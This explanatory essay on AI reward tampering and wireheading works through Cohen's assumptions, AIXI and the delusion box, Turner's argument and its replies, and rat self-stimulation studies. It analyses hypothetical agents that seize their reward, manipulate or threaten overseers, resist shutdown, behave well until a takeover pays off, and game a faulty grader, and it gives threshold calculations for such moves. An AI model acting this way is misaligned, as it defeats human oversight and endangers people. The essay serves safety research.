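1. **The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.** This is why the signal hypothesis would occur to it. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a system that talks to a depressed patient. It could hardly outperform a human therapist unless it was at least as good at guessing what caused the depression and what might relieve it.
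2. **It plans rationally when it is uncertain, weighing the cost of information against its value.** Otherwise it might pass up a test that was worth running.
3. **It has no large built-in bias against the signal hypothesis.** This keeps the prior probability high enough for a test to be worthwhile.
4. **The test costs little, whichever hypothesis is true.** A high enough cost would cancel the gain.
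5. **If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.** This supplies a way for the agent to gain lasting control of its reward.
6. **A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.** People who tried to stop it would be the less capable side.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs the test and adopts the signal hypothesis, and the last two concern what it could do afterwards. A commenter on Cohen's essay could follow the argument that agents would interfere with their reward, but did not see how the six assumptions alone led to a catastrophe.

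Cohen later noticed that the list omitted the assumption that the agent can run a test. Suppose it stops receiving rewards, knows this, and tries to maximise the reward it would have received. It then has no way to test which hypothesis is right, so its best plan is to serve both according to their probabilities. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and guard it, and also work to raise the number on the box. Cohen fitted this case under the fourth assumption by treating an impossible test as infinitely expensive, which he admitted was a technicality.

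The essay also gives his estimates of how likely each assumption is to fail for very advanced agents that are not deliberately designed to avoid it. He doubted the second, third and fourth most. For example, he gave a 40% chance that the second would fail for at least 40% of such agents. But he gave only a 10% chance that all of these agents would violate at least one assumption, and a single agent that satisfied all six would be enough for the catastrophe he feared. These numbers are his own judgements, and he deliberately made them optimistic.

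### Could trainers rule out the signal hypothesis?

The third assumption can fail for a chess program. If an agent has only ever seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a short explanation of its whole experience. The signal hypothesis is longer, because it would have to describe the Earth, a computer that simulates chess and a memory cell that records the result. Cohen accepts that such a program would dismiss the signal hypothesis without testing it.

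He does not expect this to protect agents working in the real world. They would need to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the signal hypothesis would add little to what they already had to represent. Developers could confine an agent to a toy world and use its solutions outside, as they do with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But a dangerously capable AI could be better than its developers at finding useful toy problems, so they would have little reason to confine it to one. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that an agent should find both hypotheses plausible unless it has strong innate convictions about "minor" details of the world.

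The bias would not have to be enormous for the agent to skip the test. One standard way of setting priors halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. With the numbers in the table, the break-even odds are about 1 to 670. If the signal hypothesis took ten more bits to describe than the world hypothesis, its odds would be 1 to 1,024 (2¹⁰), and the agent would skip the test. With a million steps left, twenty extra bits would be enough to make it skip.

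Nobody knows how to guarantee that a system will favor the world hypothesis even slightly, though this sounds achievable. The magic box example makes that hypothesis look simple, but with a real person at a keyboard it becomes "reward depends on how satisfied this person is", which may well take longer to describe than "reward is the number from the keyboard".

One of the podcast's hosts suggested teaching the agent the difference by holding up the piece of paper a few times during training and telling it that those rewards were not real. Cohen replied that the trainers would need some way of telling it. If they pressed a button to cancel a reward, the agent could adopt a revised signal hypothesis, that reward equals what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. This and the world hypothesis would both fit all the training examples, so the ambiguity would remain, and the agent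 might also learn to control the button.

Punishing the agent for tampering has the same problem. If the trainers give it a 0 whenever they see the paper, it may learn that paper in front of the camera is bad, or that paper is bad when the trainers can see it. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen conceded that such examples make the signal hypothesis more complicated, and that enough of them might stop an agent from considering it. He said he would like to see people investigate this. However, I expect one version of the hypothesis, that reward is whatever number the agent finally receives, to fit all such examples without needing exceptions for buttons or punishments.

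Other kinds of feedback share the problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches what people do and infers their goal. It may conclude that they were trying to bring about good outcomes, or to get human-like actions recorded in the machine. Cohen thinks a machine might be somewhat more likely to rule out the recorded signal as the goal here than when it learns from reward.

A cautious agent might also refuse the test. In the table, honest work earns 600 under either hypothesis, but testing earns only 599.4 if the world hypothesis is true. An agent that judged each plan by its worst plausible outcome would therefore keep working. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes such an agent, which is one of the proposed remedies. The agent violates the second assumption, and Cohen says he had to design it on purpose. He expects ordinary progress in reinforcement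 learning to produce agents that do run such tests.

One reason for an agent to test what earns its reward is to avoid misreading what the reward is for. Suppose an agent learns a video game in which the star it has to collect is always at the right-hand edge of the screen. It can't tell whether it gets its reward for reaching the star or for going right. When a new level puts the star on the left, a sensible agent tries one of the two, sees whether a reward follows and adjusts. An agent that never experimented this way could keep making the wrong choice, much as the tank detector kept detecting the weather instead of tanks.

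### Does the argument apply only to ideal planners?

The agent in the thought experiment models the world, infers what produces its reward and picks the actions it expects to bring the most. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes that training with reward produces such agents. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers being rewarded for a task it hasn't done, such as eating pizza, to doing the task unrewarded. In a note added in 2023, he limited the essay's argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of the world. Cohen and colleagues start from an agent that has such a model, so the two positions conflict less than they seem.

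Some of the disagreement is also about words. Cohen uses "reward" for whatever the agent is trying to increase, and his agent is uncertain which event in the world that is. He would describe a chess program as believing that reward comes from winning, while someone else would say it just wants to win.

But Cohen thinks that sufficiently capable trained systems will pursue reward deliberately. He imagines a system that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few plays finding out what raises the score and the rest raising it. In his view, this is deliberately maximising reward, however the system came to do it, and a system with that skill would have no reason to use it only in games.

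The commenter on Cohen's essay answered that forming a hypothesis about reward is different from being driven by it. A monk may realise that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and still refuse them, because he knows they would change what he wants. Similarly, an agent might chase high scores because it likes video games or is competitive. Cohen replied that the agent's deeper motive makes no difference. If it learns what success is from the rewards it observes, and then pursues success, it satisfies the first four assumptions. He compared this to predicting that Edward Snowden, who leaked American intelligence secrets, would probably go to jail if he tried to enter the White House, whatever his reason for trying.

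The comparison works only once Snowden has decided to go, and his motive affects that decision. Someone who plays a game out of competitiveness will study how it awards points, but may have no interest in editing the scoreboard. Following the motive and following the score lead to the same actions until something like the piece of paper separates them, and then it matters which one the player follows. Cohen's video-game example shows that a system needs to use reward as evidence about what to do in unfamiliar tasks, but not that it would still follow the reward after learning that the number was false.

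## What would a powerful system do with a reward it could control?

Suppose an agent comes to value its reward signal, perhaps because nothing in its experience could rule that goal out. It can then get reward by honest work, by manipulating the people who give the reward, or by tampering with the equipment. Which method yields the most reward depends on how powerful the agent is.

In *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), Marcus Hutter remarked that a sufficiently intelligent agent might get more reward from its human teachers by manipulating them psychologically or threatening them. He thought any intelligence superior to ours could do this. An agent with nobody to manipulate might hack into its reward feedback directly, but Hutter expected it not to, since hacking was unlikely to help it survive. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he similarly wrote that a pure reward maximiser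 would probably threaten its teachers but probably wouldn't hack its reward system, which he called taking drugs, because it would die and miss all later reward.

Omohundro (2008) began *The Basic AI Drives* with a chess-playing robot. He argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. These actions would help it win more games, and they would also help a reward-seeking agent collect more reward.

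Omohundro didn't expect his chess machine to cheat, though. In a passage that Yampolskiy (2014) quotes in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, the machine keeps a count of its wins in memory and could raise that count directly. If its goal refers to actual games of chess, it will predict that raising the count wins no games, and it will work to prevent such a change. An agent whose goal is the count itself has no reason not to raise it. Daniel Dewey made this the central problem of *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued that reinforcement learning can only define agents that aim at reward, so highly intelligent ones will often pursue goals that conflict with ours.

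In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave several examples of what he called "perverse instantiation". In one, a machine forces people to smile, and when its makers forbid it to interfere with people's facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. In another, a machine with the goal of maximising its future reward signal short-circuits the reward pathway and holds the signal at its maximum. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) treats the problem as corruption of the reward generator, which in his designs is the human population.

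### AIXI and the delusion box

Hutter's answers concerned AIXI, an agent he had defined as an ideal reward maximiser. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes it as a Bayesian agent that starts with some belief in every environment a computer could simulate. It gives each program that could be producing its experience a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It discards the programs that contradict what it has observed, works out what the rest predict for every possible course of action, and takes the action with the highest expected total future reward. No computer can carry out this calculation in full, but AIXI is useful as a thought experiment because nobody can blame its bad behaviour on a lack of intelligence.

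*Embedded Agency* (2019) imagines that AIXI's programmers press a button whenever they like what it has done. They hope it will use its intelligence to work out what they value. But it might behave as they intend during training while planning to take control after deployment. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) reviews the arguments that AIXI would seek arbitrary power, including power over people, to intervene in its own reward.

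In the standard mathematics, AIXI sits outside its environment and cannot touch its own inputs. Ring and Orseau (2011) dropped this assumption in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They placed an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent acts on the world and also sends the box a program, which can replace any part of what the agent is about to observe. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau considered four agents that all plan as AIXI does but value different things:

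| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observations | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Avoids relying on it |

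The first agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to use it. If honest behaviour earns it an average reward of r per step, it will start using the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. For r = 0.6, that is about 71%. The goal-seeking agent may need far less evidence, because Ring and Orseau halved the value of its goal for every step of delay. If it needs ten steps to reach the goal honestly, but the box can produce convincing observations in three, it will use the box once it thinks there is a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists.

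The knowledge-seeking agent is different because it writes the box's program itself, so it can learn from the output that the box exists, but nothing about the world on the other side. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent might be the best basis for a general AI, but that seems too optimistic, since an agent that wants to learn as much as possible about people could find it informative to experiment on them. Designers can also give an agent goals that refer to its model of the world instead of its observations, as Hibbard proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011).

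*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents small approximations of these agents that run in a web browser. In one demonstration, an agent that plans six steps ahead searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets it modify its sensors so that every reward reads as the largest whole number the program can safely represent, roughly 10¹⁶. The agent explores normally until this second tile is within six steps, then heads straight for it and does nothing useful afterwards. Aslanides designed the maze to illustrate the argument, so the result isn't evidence that such opportunities are common. But it does show how much the agent's behaviour depends on how far ahead it plans.

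Two of the knowledge-seeking agents valued observations they could not predict, as Ring and Orseau's agent does. When Aslanides put a source of random noise next to their starting position, they watched it constantly instead of exploring the maze. A third agent, which valued changes in its own beliefs, ignored the noise and explored.

### When would the agent try to seize its reward?

The delusion box is free and always works. A real agent might fail, and people might shut it down for trying. Suppose that honest work pays h per step and that an attempt to seize the signal succeeds with probability p. After a success, the agent receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step. After a failure, it receives nothing. With a discount factor of γ, the two plans are worth

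honest work: h + γh + γ²h + … = h/(1 − γ)

an attempt: p/(1 − γ)

The agent should therefore try when p is greater than h. The discount factor cancels out, because this attempt takes no time.

If honest work yields a reward of 0.6, an agent with a 10% or even a 59% chance of a successful takeover will work honestly, but at 61% it will try to take over. Bostrom called this sudden change of behaviour a "treacherous turn". The agent's goal has not changed, and anyone who watched it until then saw only good work. An agent that valued the referent, such as the residents' happiness, would have produced the same record, so people can't use the record to tell the two apart. Good conduct while an agent is weak is therefore poor evidence of what it will do when it is strong.

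The evidence is stronger if the agent would lose little by failing. Suppose people who caught it tampering only repaired the equipment and put the agent back to work. A failed attempt would still leave it with h per step, so any chance of success, however small, would give it a reason to try. An agent that passes up many such opportunities probably doesn't value the signal, unless it thinks failure would have worse consequences than people have disclosed.

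An agent that has passed the threshold may still do better to wait. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares a reward-seeking AI to a grizzly bear that performs for fish. Once the bear understands where the fish come from, it has no reason to care about the performance. But an AI in that position would have to worry about its operators noticing the tampering, so it would try to preserve itself and gain power until it could tamper with its reward safely.

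Suppose an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 gets a reward of 0.6 per step for honest work and has a 70% chance of succeeding if it tries to take control of its reward now. Waiting one step gives it another 0.6 but slightly delays the larger reward, so waiting is better if its chance of success will rise to just over 70.1%. If people also had a 1% chance of replacing the agent before the next step, its chance of success would have to rise to about 70.8%. Frequent replacement therefore gives the agent a reason to act earlier, when it is more likely to fail.

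A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* expected a weak machine with an uncapped reward to please its programmers mainly to keep their trust. He suggested that it might even try to convince them that it had understood the objective morality behind their training. Suppose the machine gets 10 smiles a day by pleasing people and could get a million a day by manufacturing faces. Trying to manufacture them is then worthwhile if the chance of success is better than 1 in 100,000.

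A cap on reward raises the threshold from 1 in 100,000 to h, but the commenter's point about motives still holds if the horizon is long. Suppose an agent works honestly for ten steps, earning a reward of 0.6 per step, and is then certain to succeed at a takeover. With γ = 0.99, the honest work contributes 5.7 to its discounted total and the takeover contributes 90.4. With γ = 0.5, the honest work contributes 1.2 and the takeover 0.002, so the short-sighted agent would be motivated almost entirely by the reward for honest work.

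Risk aversion also makes an attempt less attractive. The calculation so far assumes that the agent treats a gamble as equal to a sure thing with the same average reward. Suppose instead that it values the square root of its total reward, so that each extra unit counts for less. It should then try only if p is greater than √h, which is 77% when honest work yields 0.6. A high reward for honest work has a similar effect, since an agent that gets 0.95 honestly needs at least a 95% chance of success. Neither would restrain an agent that was almost certain to succeed, which is the case that worries people about superintelligence.

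### Would an agent that controls its own reward harm anyone?

Some people conclude that an agent that has seized its reward would be harmless, because it already has what it values. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach suggested in a tongue-in-cheek tweet that a superintelligent AI won't bother with anything harder than hacking its reward function. He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. Jason Kottke's blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* applies it to Bostrom's best-known example, a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. On this view, the machine would foresee the enormous effort and alter itself to stop caring about paperclips. The post also quotes Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which clever machines consider whether it is easier to do a task or to get out of it.

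Yampolskiy reports a similar belief, that a system able to understand and change itself would produce its own reward and do nothing useful for us. People would then have no reason to pay for such machines. In another version of the argument, wireheading is a safeguard, because a system clever enough to hack its reward has no need to become cleverer. A developer might even protect the reward with a puzzle of known difficulty, so that a system that became too intelligent would solve it, reward itself and stop.

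In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) suggested that the reinforcement learning agents of the time might be unable to protect or improve their own hardware, and might never become superintelligent, because they did not model themselves. This is a fair point about simple agents, but nothing in the goal of maximising reward prevents an agent from learning that its reward depends on a computer that needs electricity.

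The main reply to these arguments is that the agent must guard its reward after seizing it. The agent still chooses actions by the future reward they bring, and people can end that reward by switching the agent off. They would have good reason to, since the agent would be using their equipment and doing no work.

Let ε be the chance, at each step, that somebody interrupts the reward for good. The agent receives 1 now. With probability 1 − ε it is still in control at the next step, where its prospects are the same as before. The value V of its position is therefore

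V = 1 + γ(1 − ε)V, which gives V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

| Discount factor γ | Risk of 1% per step | Risk of 0.1% per step | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

An agent with γ = 0.99 can double its expected reward by removing a 1% risk of interruption at each step. With γ = 0.5, the same precaution adds only about 1%. As a rough rule, a risk matters to the agent if the interruption is likely to come within the agent's horizon. A household robot that looked a day ahead would gain a lot by preventing its owner from switching it off tonight, but almost nothing by preparing for a danger in the next century.

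Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion by considering an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. In the simplest case, the only alternative is a "simpleton" program that always sets its own reward to 0. The original agent uses the delusion box to receive a reward of 1 at every step, so it maximises its reward by keeping its code intact for as long as possible, exactly as an agent whose only goal was to survive would do. They argued this rigorously only for the simplest case, but expected it to hold more widely.

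Their model also shows which agents Hutter's answer about drugs applies to. A far-sighted agent would avoid hacking its reward if doing so left it as helpless as an addict. But the reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and let the rest of its input through the box unchanged, so it can still see danger coming. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their view of the world with a false one, so they are more like human addicts and presumably easier to switch off.

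An agent that could edit its own forecasts to predict permanent safety would still have reason to stay on guard, because it would judge the edit using its current forecasts. It expects people to switch it off if it stops watching for them, so the edit would look like a bad plan. But an agent that didn't understand which program it was editing might disable itself this way by accident.

Bach's theorem also assumes that agents prefer to avoid effort. People avoid hard tasks partly because effort is unpleasant, but an agent that receives a reward of 1 whatever it does loses no reward by spending all its time on defences. Designers could change this by penalising effort. If complete protection reduced the reward by 0.001 at every step, an agent with γ = 0.99 would remove any risk above about 1 in 100,000 per step and tolerate a smaller one.

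Developers would also weaken this safety valve, because they would treat a machine that rewards itself and stops working as a failed product, switch it off, close the loophole and try again. Each attempt would remove another easy way to seize the reward, so the first system to seize its reward and keep it would be one that could get past its developers' defences. Yampolskiy suggests that competition might weed out machines that wirehead, because they would stagnate while others improved, but he doubts this would work on a superintelligence without rivals.

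An agent could guard its reward without violence. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats as ways for an agent to reach a safe state. Attacking the people who might interfere would also be risky. Suppose an attack removes all risk if it succeeds and ends the agent's reward if it fails. The agent should attack only if its chance of success is greater than its present value divided by its value without any risk. A far-sighted agent (γ = 0.99) would need a chance of about 50% if people pose a 1% risk per step, and 91% if they pose a 0.1% risk. A short-sighted agent (γ = 0.5) facing a 1% risk would need 99%.

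A sufficiently powerful agent might be that sure. Yampolskiy's list of dangers includes a machine that subdues or kills everyone to minimise the number of things that could lower its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that the machine would also need electricity and replacement parts for as long as it wanted reward. To secure them, it might take control of much of human society and the economy. People might not recognise what was happening, since, as Hibbard argues, an AI would be more likely to defeat us by outwitting us than by force.

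How far the agent would go depends on whether its reward has a ceiling. Yampolskiy notes that without one, it might convert the matter of the universe into memory to store an ever larger number. If the reward is capped at 1 per step, an agent already receiving the maximum can gain only by reducing the risk of losing it, and each reduction is worth less than the last. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, cutting the risk at each step from 1% to 0.1% adds 41 to the value of its future reward, removing the remaining 0.1% adds 9, and removing a risk of one in a million adds 0.01.

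Bostrom argued that even wireheading, which looks self-limiting, would lead a dominant superintelligence to keep expanding, because more resources could always reduce some remaining risk. That holds if the agent loses nothing by expanding and faces no new dangers from it. The agent could stop long before it filled the galaxy if its reward were capped and effort carried a small penalty, or if it cared only about reward over the next few days. But it would first deal with the people who can reach its off switch, because they are the nearest and most obvious risk.

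## Do creatures that learn from reward come to want the reward itself?

AIXI and the agents with the delusion box pursue reward because their inventors defined them that way. To train a neural network, engineers choose a procedure that adjusts it when reward arrives. Any goals the network has result from a very large number of these adjustments, rather than from a definition. The case against reward buttons assumes that the network's main goal will be reward itself. Animals also learn from reward, and since the 1950s scientists have been able to let an animal control its own reward.

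### Rats that could stimulate their own brains

The psychologist James Olds made the discovery by accident at McGill University while giving rats brief electric pulses through electrodes in their brains. One electrode missed its target. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he gave the pulses with a hand-held button and noticed that this rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last one. According to his own 1956 account, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, he and his colleagues could steer the rat to almost any spot in its box by giving a pulse for each step in the right direction. They then kept it without food for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with mash in both arms. The rat stopped halfway along the right arm, where it could get a pulse, and never went on to the food.

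Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats work the switch themselves. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, pressing a large lever sent current into the rat's brain during the first three hours and did nothing during the next 30 minutes. Olds and Milner divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed at least once. If it pressed more while the lever was live, they classed that part of the brain as rewarding. The effect was extreme in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, and they thought it might be stronger than that of any reward used before in animal experiments. At other sites the rats did all they could to avoid the current, and at many it made no difference.

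Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that when the pedal delivered no current, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it was in the way when the rat looked out of the box, and five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal sent current to the rat's brain, the rate ranged from about 200 presses an hour for electrodes at the front of the forebrain to as many as 7,000 for electrodes in part of the midbrain.

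An animal that presses a pedal twice a second for brain stimulation might be acting compulsively rather than pursuing the stimulation. Olds tested this with a maze that had the pedal at its far end. The rats' average time on the first run of the day, before they had received any stimulation that day, fell from over 100 seconds to about 50, then 30, then 12 on successive days. They had evidently learned where the stimulation was and went to get it. In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next lever. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal.

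The rats' appetite for stimulation was sometimes limited. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. But a rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for one hour a day, and still only 1,000 times in 24 hours when the pedal was always available.

The evidence is mixed for the common claim that such rats will starve. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* summarises a series of studies in which rats chose stimulation over food even when this led to starvation, but disputes the usual conclusion that stimulation overrides the need to eat. In its own experiment, rats received continuous stimulation for up to six weeks, lost some weight, and then gained it back. But the experimenters controlled the current,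 so these rats never had to leave a lever to eat. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (McMurray, Conway and Roitman, 2017), rats could choose between stimulation and sugar pellets, and they either preferred the sugar or had no preference. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that animals prefer direct reward to everything else.

Still, the pull of brain stimulation can be very strong. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts an unpublished story about macaques that would not let go of the device that stimulated their brains. A mechanic at their air-force base eventually rigged up an aeroplane's landing-gear motor to drag it out of their hands.

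Newer experiments use light to activate only the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger central to reward. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues found that mice readily learned to press a lever for this stimulation (*Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, 2013). Unlike mice working for food, these mice did not slow down as they got more of it.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, added a punishment. Their mice spent 11 days learning to poke their noses into a hole for light stimulation. Then, for an hour a day over three days, every third stimulation came with a shock to the feet. Some mice soon cut back, but 6 of 20 in each of two groups, and 12 of 24 in another, carried on. The persistent mice were about as sensitive to pain as the rest. They also worked about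 as hard for the stimulation in a separate test of motivation, although they had taken more of it during training. Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, found a similar split with cocaine, which only a fraction of their mice kept taking at the risk of a shock.

Yang and colleagues also changed how many mice persisted by altering activity in the superior colliculus, a midbrain region involved in defence against threats. Suppressing this activity raised the number from 6 to 16 of 20 in one group, and increasing it lowered the number from 12 to 7 in the group of 24. What an animal will give up for direct reward therefore depends on more than how much it wants the reward.

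In all of these experiments, people installed the wire or fibre and put the lever within reach. The rats pressed it by accident, felt the result and wanted more. None of them had worked out that food is rewarding because of what it does in the brain, then looked for a way to produce that effect directly. The experiments are good evidence that an animal that has tried direct reward will often pursue it, sometimes despite serious harm to itself, but much weaker evidence that ordinary rewards teach an animal to want the reward signal.

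### Why would anyone refuse a rewarding drug?

People can learn about a direct route to reward before they try it, and many then stay away. For example, someone may avoid a highly addictive drug for fear of addiction, even though taking it would be very rewarding. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as brains do, explains this by separating the reward function from the value function. The reward function calculates the reward for what has actually happened, while the value function is the system's learned forecast. A planner generally relies on the forecast because the events in a plan have not happened yet. The person therefore refuses the drug because the plan to take it scores badly on the value function, although the drug itself would score highly on the reward function.

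The household robot could be in the same position. Suppose honest work earns it 0.6 smiles a minute. With γ = 0.99, its forecast for honest work is then 60. A jammed counter that always reads 1 would be worth 100, but the robot has never encountered one. Residents have been annoyed when other equipment broke, so the robot's forecast for a jammed counter is 0.5, and it leaves the counter alone.

Experience would correct this. If the counter jammed by accident and stayed jammed, the learning rule given earlier, with η = 0.1, would raise the forecast by about 0.1 in the first minute. The forecast would pass 60 after about 900 minutes, and from then on the robot would have a reason to jam any counter that somebody repaired.

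Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system learns a goal that fits its rewards in training but not in new situations. CoinRun is a real game much like the imagined one with a star at the right-hand edge. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved it, the trained agent often ran past it to the end.

Byrnes thinks people overestimate how often this matters. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that if a system keeps learning while it works, the reward function corrects each mistaken forecast as soon as the system acts on it. He makes two exceptions. The correction comes too late if the action is irreversible, such as editing its own reward function or building a new AI. The system may also deliberately avoid the experience that would correct it, as the person who refuses the drug does.

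A programmer has less reason to find the drug example reassuring than most of us, who sympathise with the person who refuses. Byrnes points out that some people with an alcohol addiction take disulfiram, and some with an opioid addiction take naltrexone. Taking these drugs in effect edits their reward function to agree with their values. An AI that did this would have overruled the people who wrote its reward function, whether or not its own values were good.

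### Turner's argument

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) generalizes from such examples, starting with how reward changes a network. Suppose you go out for pizza with friends and enjoy it. The reward strengthens the thoughts that got you there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". If you had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", the reward would have strengthened that thought too, and you would have become slightly more of a reward-seeker. But reward does not create that thought, and a network can earn a lot of reward without ever representing reward.

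Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, presumably something about rubbish. If the robot later understands that it could press the button itself, Turner sees no reason why it would start wanting button presses, since it has never been reinforced for wanting them.

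A simple version of the training methods he has in mind makes this concrete. The robot has a score for each action, and the scores set the probabilities through the same exponential formula that reward models use for preferences. After each action, with reward r, the scores change as follows:

- chosen action, which had probability p: up by η·r·(1 − p)
- every other action, with probability q: down by η·r·q

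Suppose tidying up pays 1 and pressing the button would pay 10. With η = 0.5, one update has these effects:

| | Tidy up | Do nothing | Press the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| After tidying up once | 69% | 31% | 0.09% |
| After pressing the button once instead | 13% | 23% | 64% |

When the robot tidies up, it becomes slightly less likely to press the button, and the reward of 10 it would have received for pressing plays no part in the calculation. But a single press makes the button the robot's most likely choice. Turner acknowledges that a robot might press it early on while trying things at random. He proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do, just as parents keep cocaine away from a baby. If the robot cares about tidying by then, it would see that pressing the button would train it to press buttons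 instead of tidying, and would decline.

That precaution works for a button on a wall but is harder to apply to the smile-camera robot, whose reward depends partly on the moods of the people it lives with. Nobody can keep those people out of its reach until it matures. During ordinary housework, the robot will discover small ways to influence their moods, such as flattering someone or keeping quiet about a broken vase, and each smile that results will reinforce the behavior that produced it.

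Turner also disputes two standard reasons for expecting trained systems to pursue reward. One is that theorems guarantee that certain learning methods end up with the policy that earns the most reward. He replies that if these theorems applied to people, we would inevitably become drug addicts. A huge reward on the other side of the world would raise the estimated value of every step towards it, until we set off to get it. The guarantee requires more thorough exploration than any real agent could manage, since an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

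The other reason to expect trained systems to want reward is that training selects for systems that get a lot of it. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that always goes with reward. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching the goal. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim in life.

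### The replies

In the Hear This Idea interview, one of the hosts used an analogy about dogs to put Turner's view to Michael Cohen. Giving a dog treats may teach it to want treats, but if you breed from the best performer in each litter, the dogs never need to learn that they are being selected. Cohen replied that if a system earned far more reward than any person could, he would need tremendous evidence to believe that it wasn't trying to.

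He also thought evolution a poor guide to future training, because it is slow and can test a disposition only in creatures that actually live with it. Sperm banks are too recent for people to have evolved to suit them. A training algorithm with a model of the world can predict which behaviour would do best in a world with sperm banks and adjust the system in advance.

This reply removes a step that Turner's argument relies on. A robot whose training includes simulated experience could "press" the button in simulation, receive a predicted reward of 10, and get the update in the last row of the table without touching the real button. Turner has limited his argument to methods without a model that can simulate experience in this way, and he accepts that AIXI would seize the button. The disagreement is over which kind of system developers will build. If a planner scores its plans directly by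 predicted reward, reward is literally its goal. If it uses a learned value function, it may still discover from what it knows about its training that reward explains its past successes, but it needs some further reason to care about reward.

Byrnes objects to the evolution analogy for a different reason. Evolution shaped our innate drives, such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, and those drives then shaped what each of us wants. Our desires are therefore two steps removed from evolution, whereas an AI's would be only one step removed from its training process, because developers will write the reward function themselves. On this view, the right comparison for an AI's reward is a person's hunger or pain, which people care about a good deal. Turner concedes something similar in a footnote. He thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without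 the pleasure. He expects intelligent systems to want reward to some extent too, but only secondarily, because goals such as tidying would form first.

The order is different for language models, which learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with it. Turner has since accepted that this weakens his case. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect ordinary training to make it a system's main goal.

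Varied training may also favour reward as a goal, as Turner acknowledges. Suppose a system trains equally on 100 kinds of task. A liking for mazes helps with only one kind, so only 1% of the training reinforces that liking, while a desire for a high score can help with all 100. Turner points out that other motives would produce the same behaviour. Wanting to do what the user asked, for example, is just as general. But the two motives lead to different behaviour when the grader makes mistakes. If the grader wrongly fails honest answers on 2 of the 100 kinds of task, a system that notices this and gives the answers the grader will pass earns full reward, while an honest system earns 98% of it. Training would then repeatedly favour the first system by a small margin.

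Byrnes expects the pressure to be strong in the brain-like systems he thinks will eventually replace language models. He expects the code of the reward function to shape their desires, though the desires wouldn't match it exactly. If these systems were rewarded for behaviour that looks good, he thinks they would learn "don't get caught" rather than "don't do bad things", because the reward can't distinguish the two. He is less worried about today's language models because he attributes most of their abilities to imitating human writing and sees training on human feedback as a small adjustment.

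### How much would a system have to care about reward?

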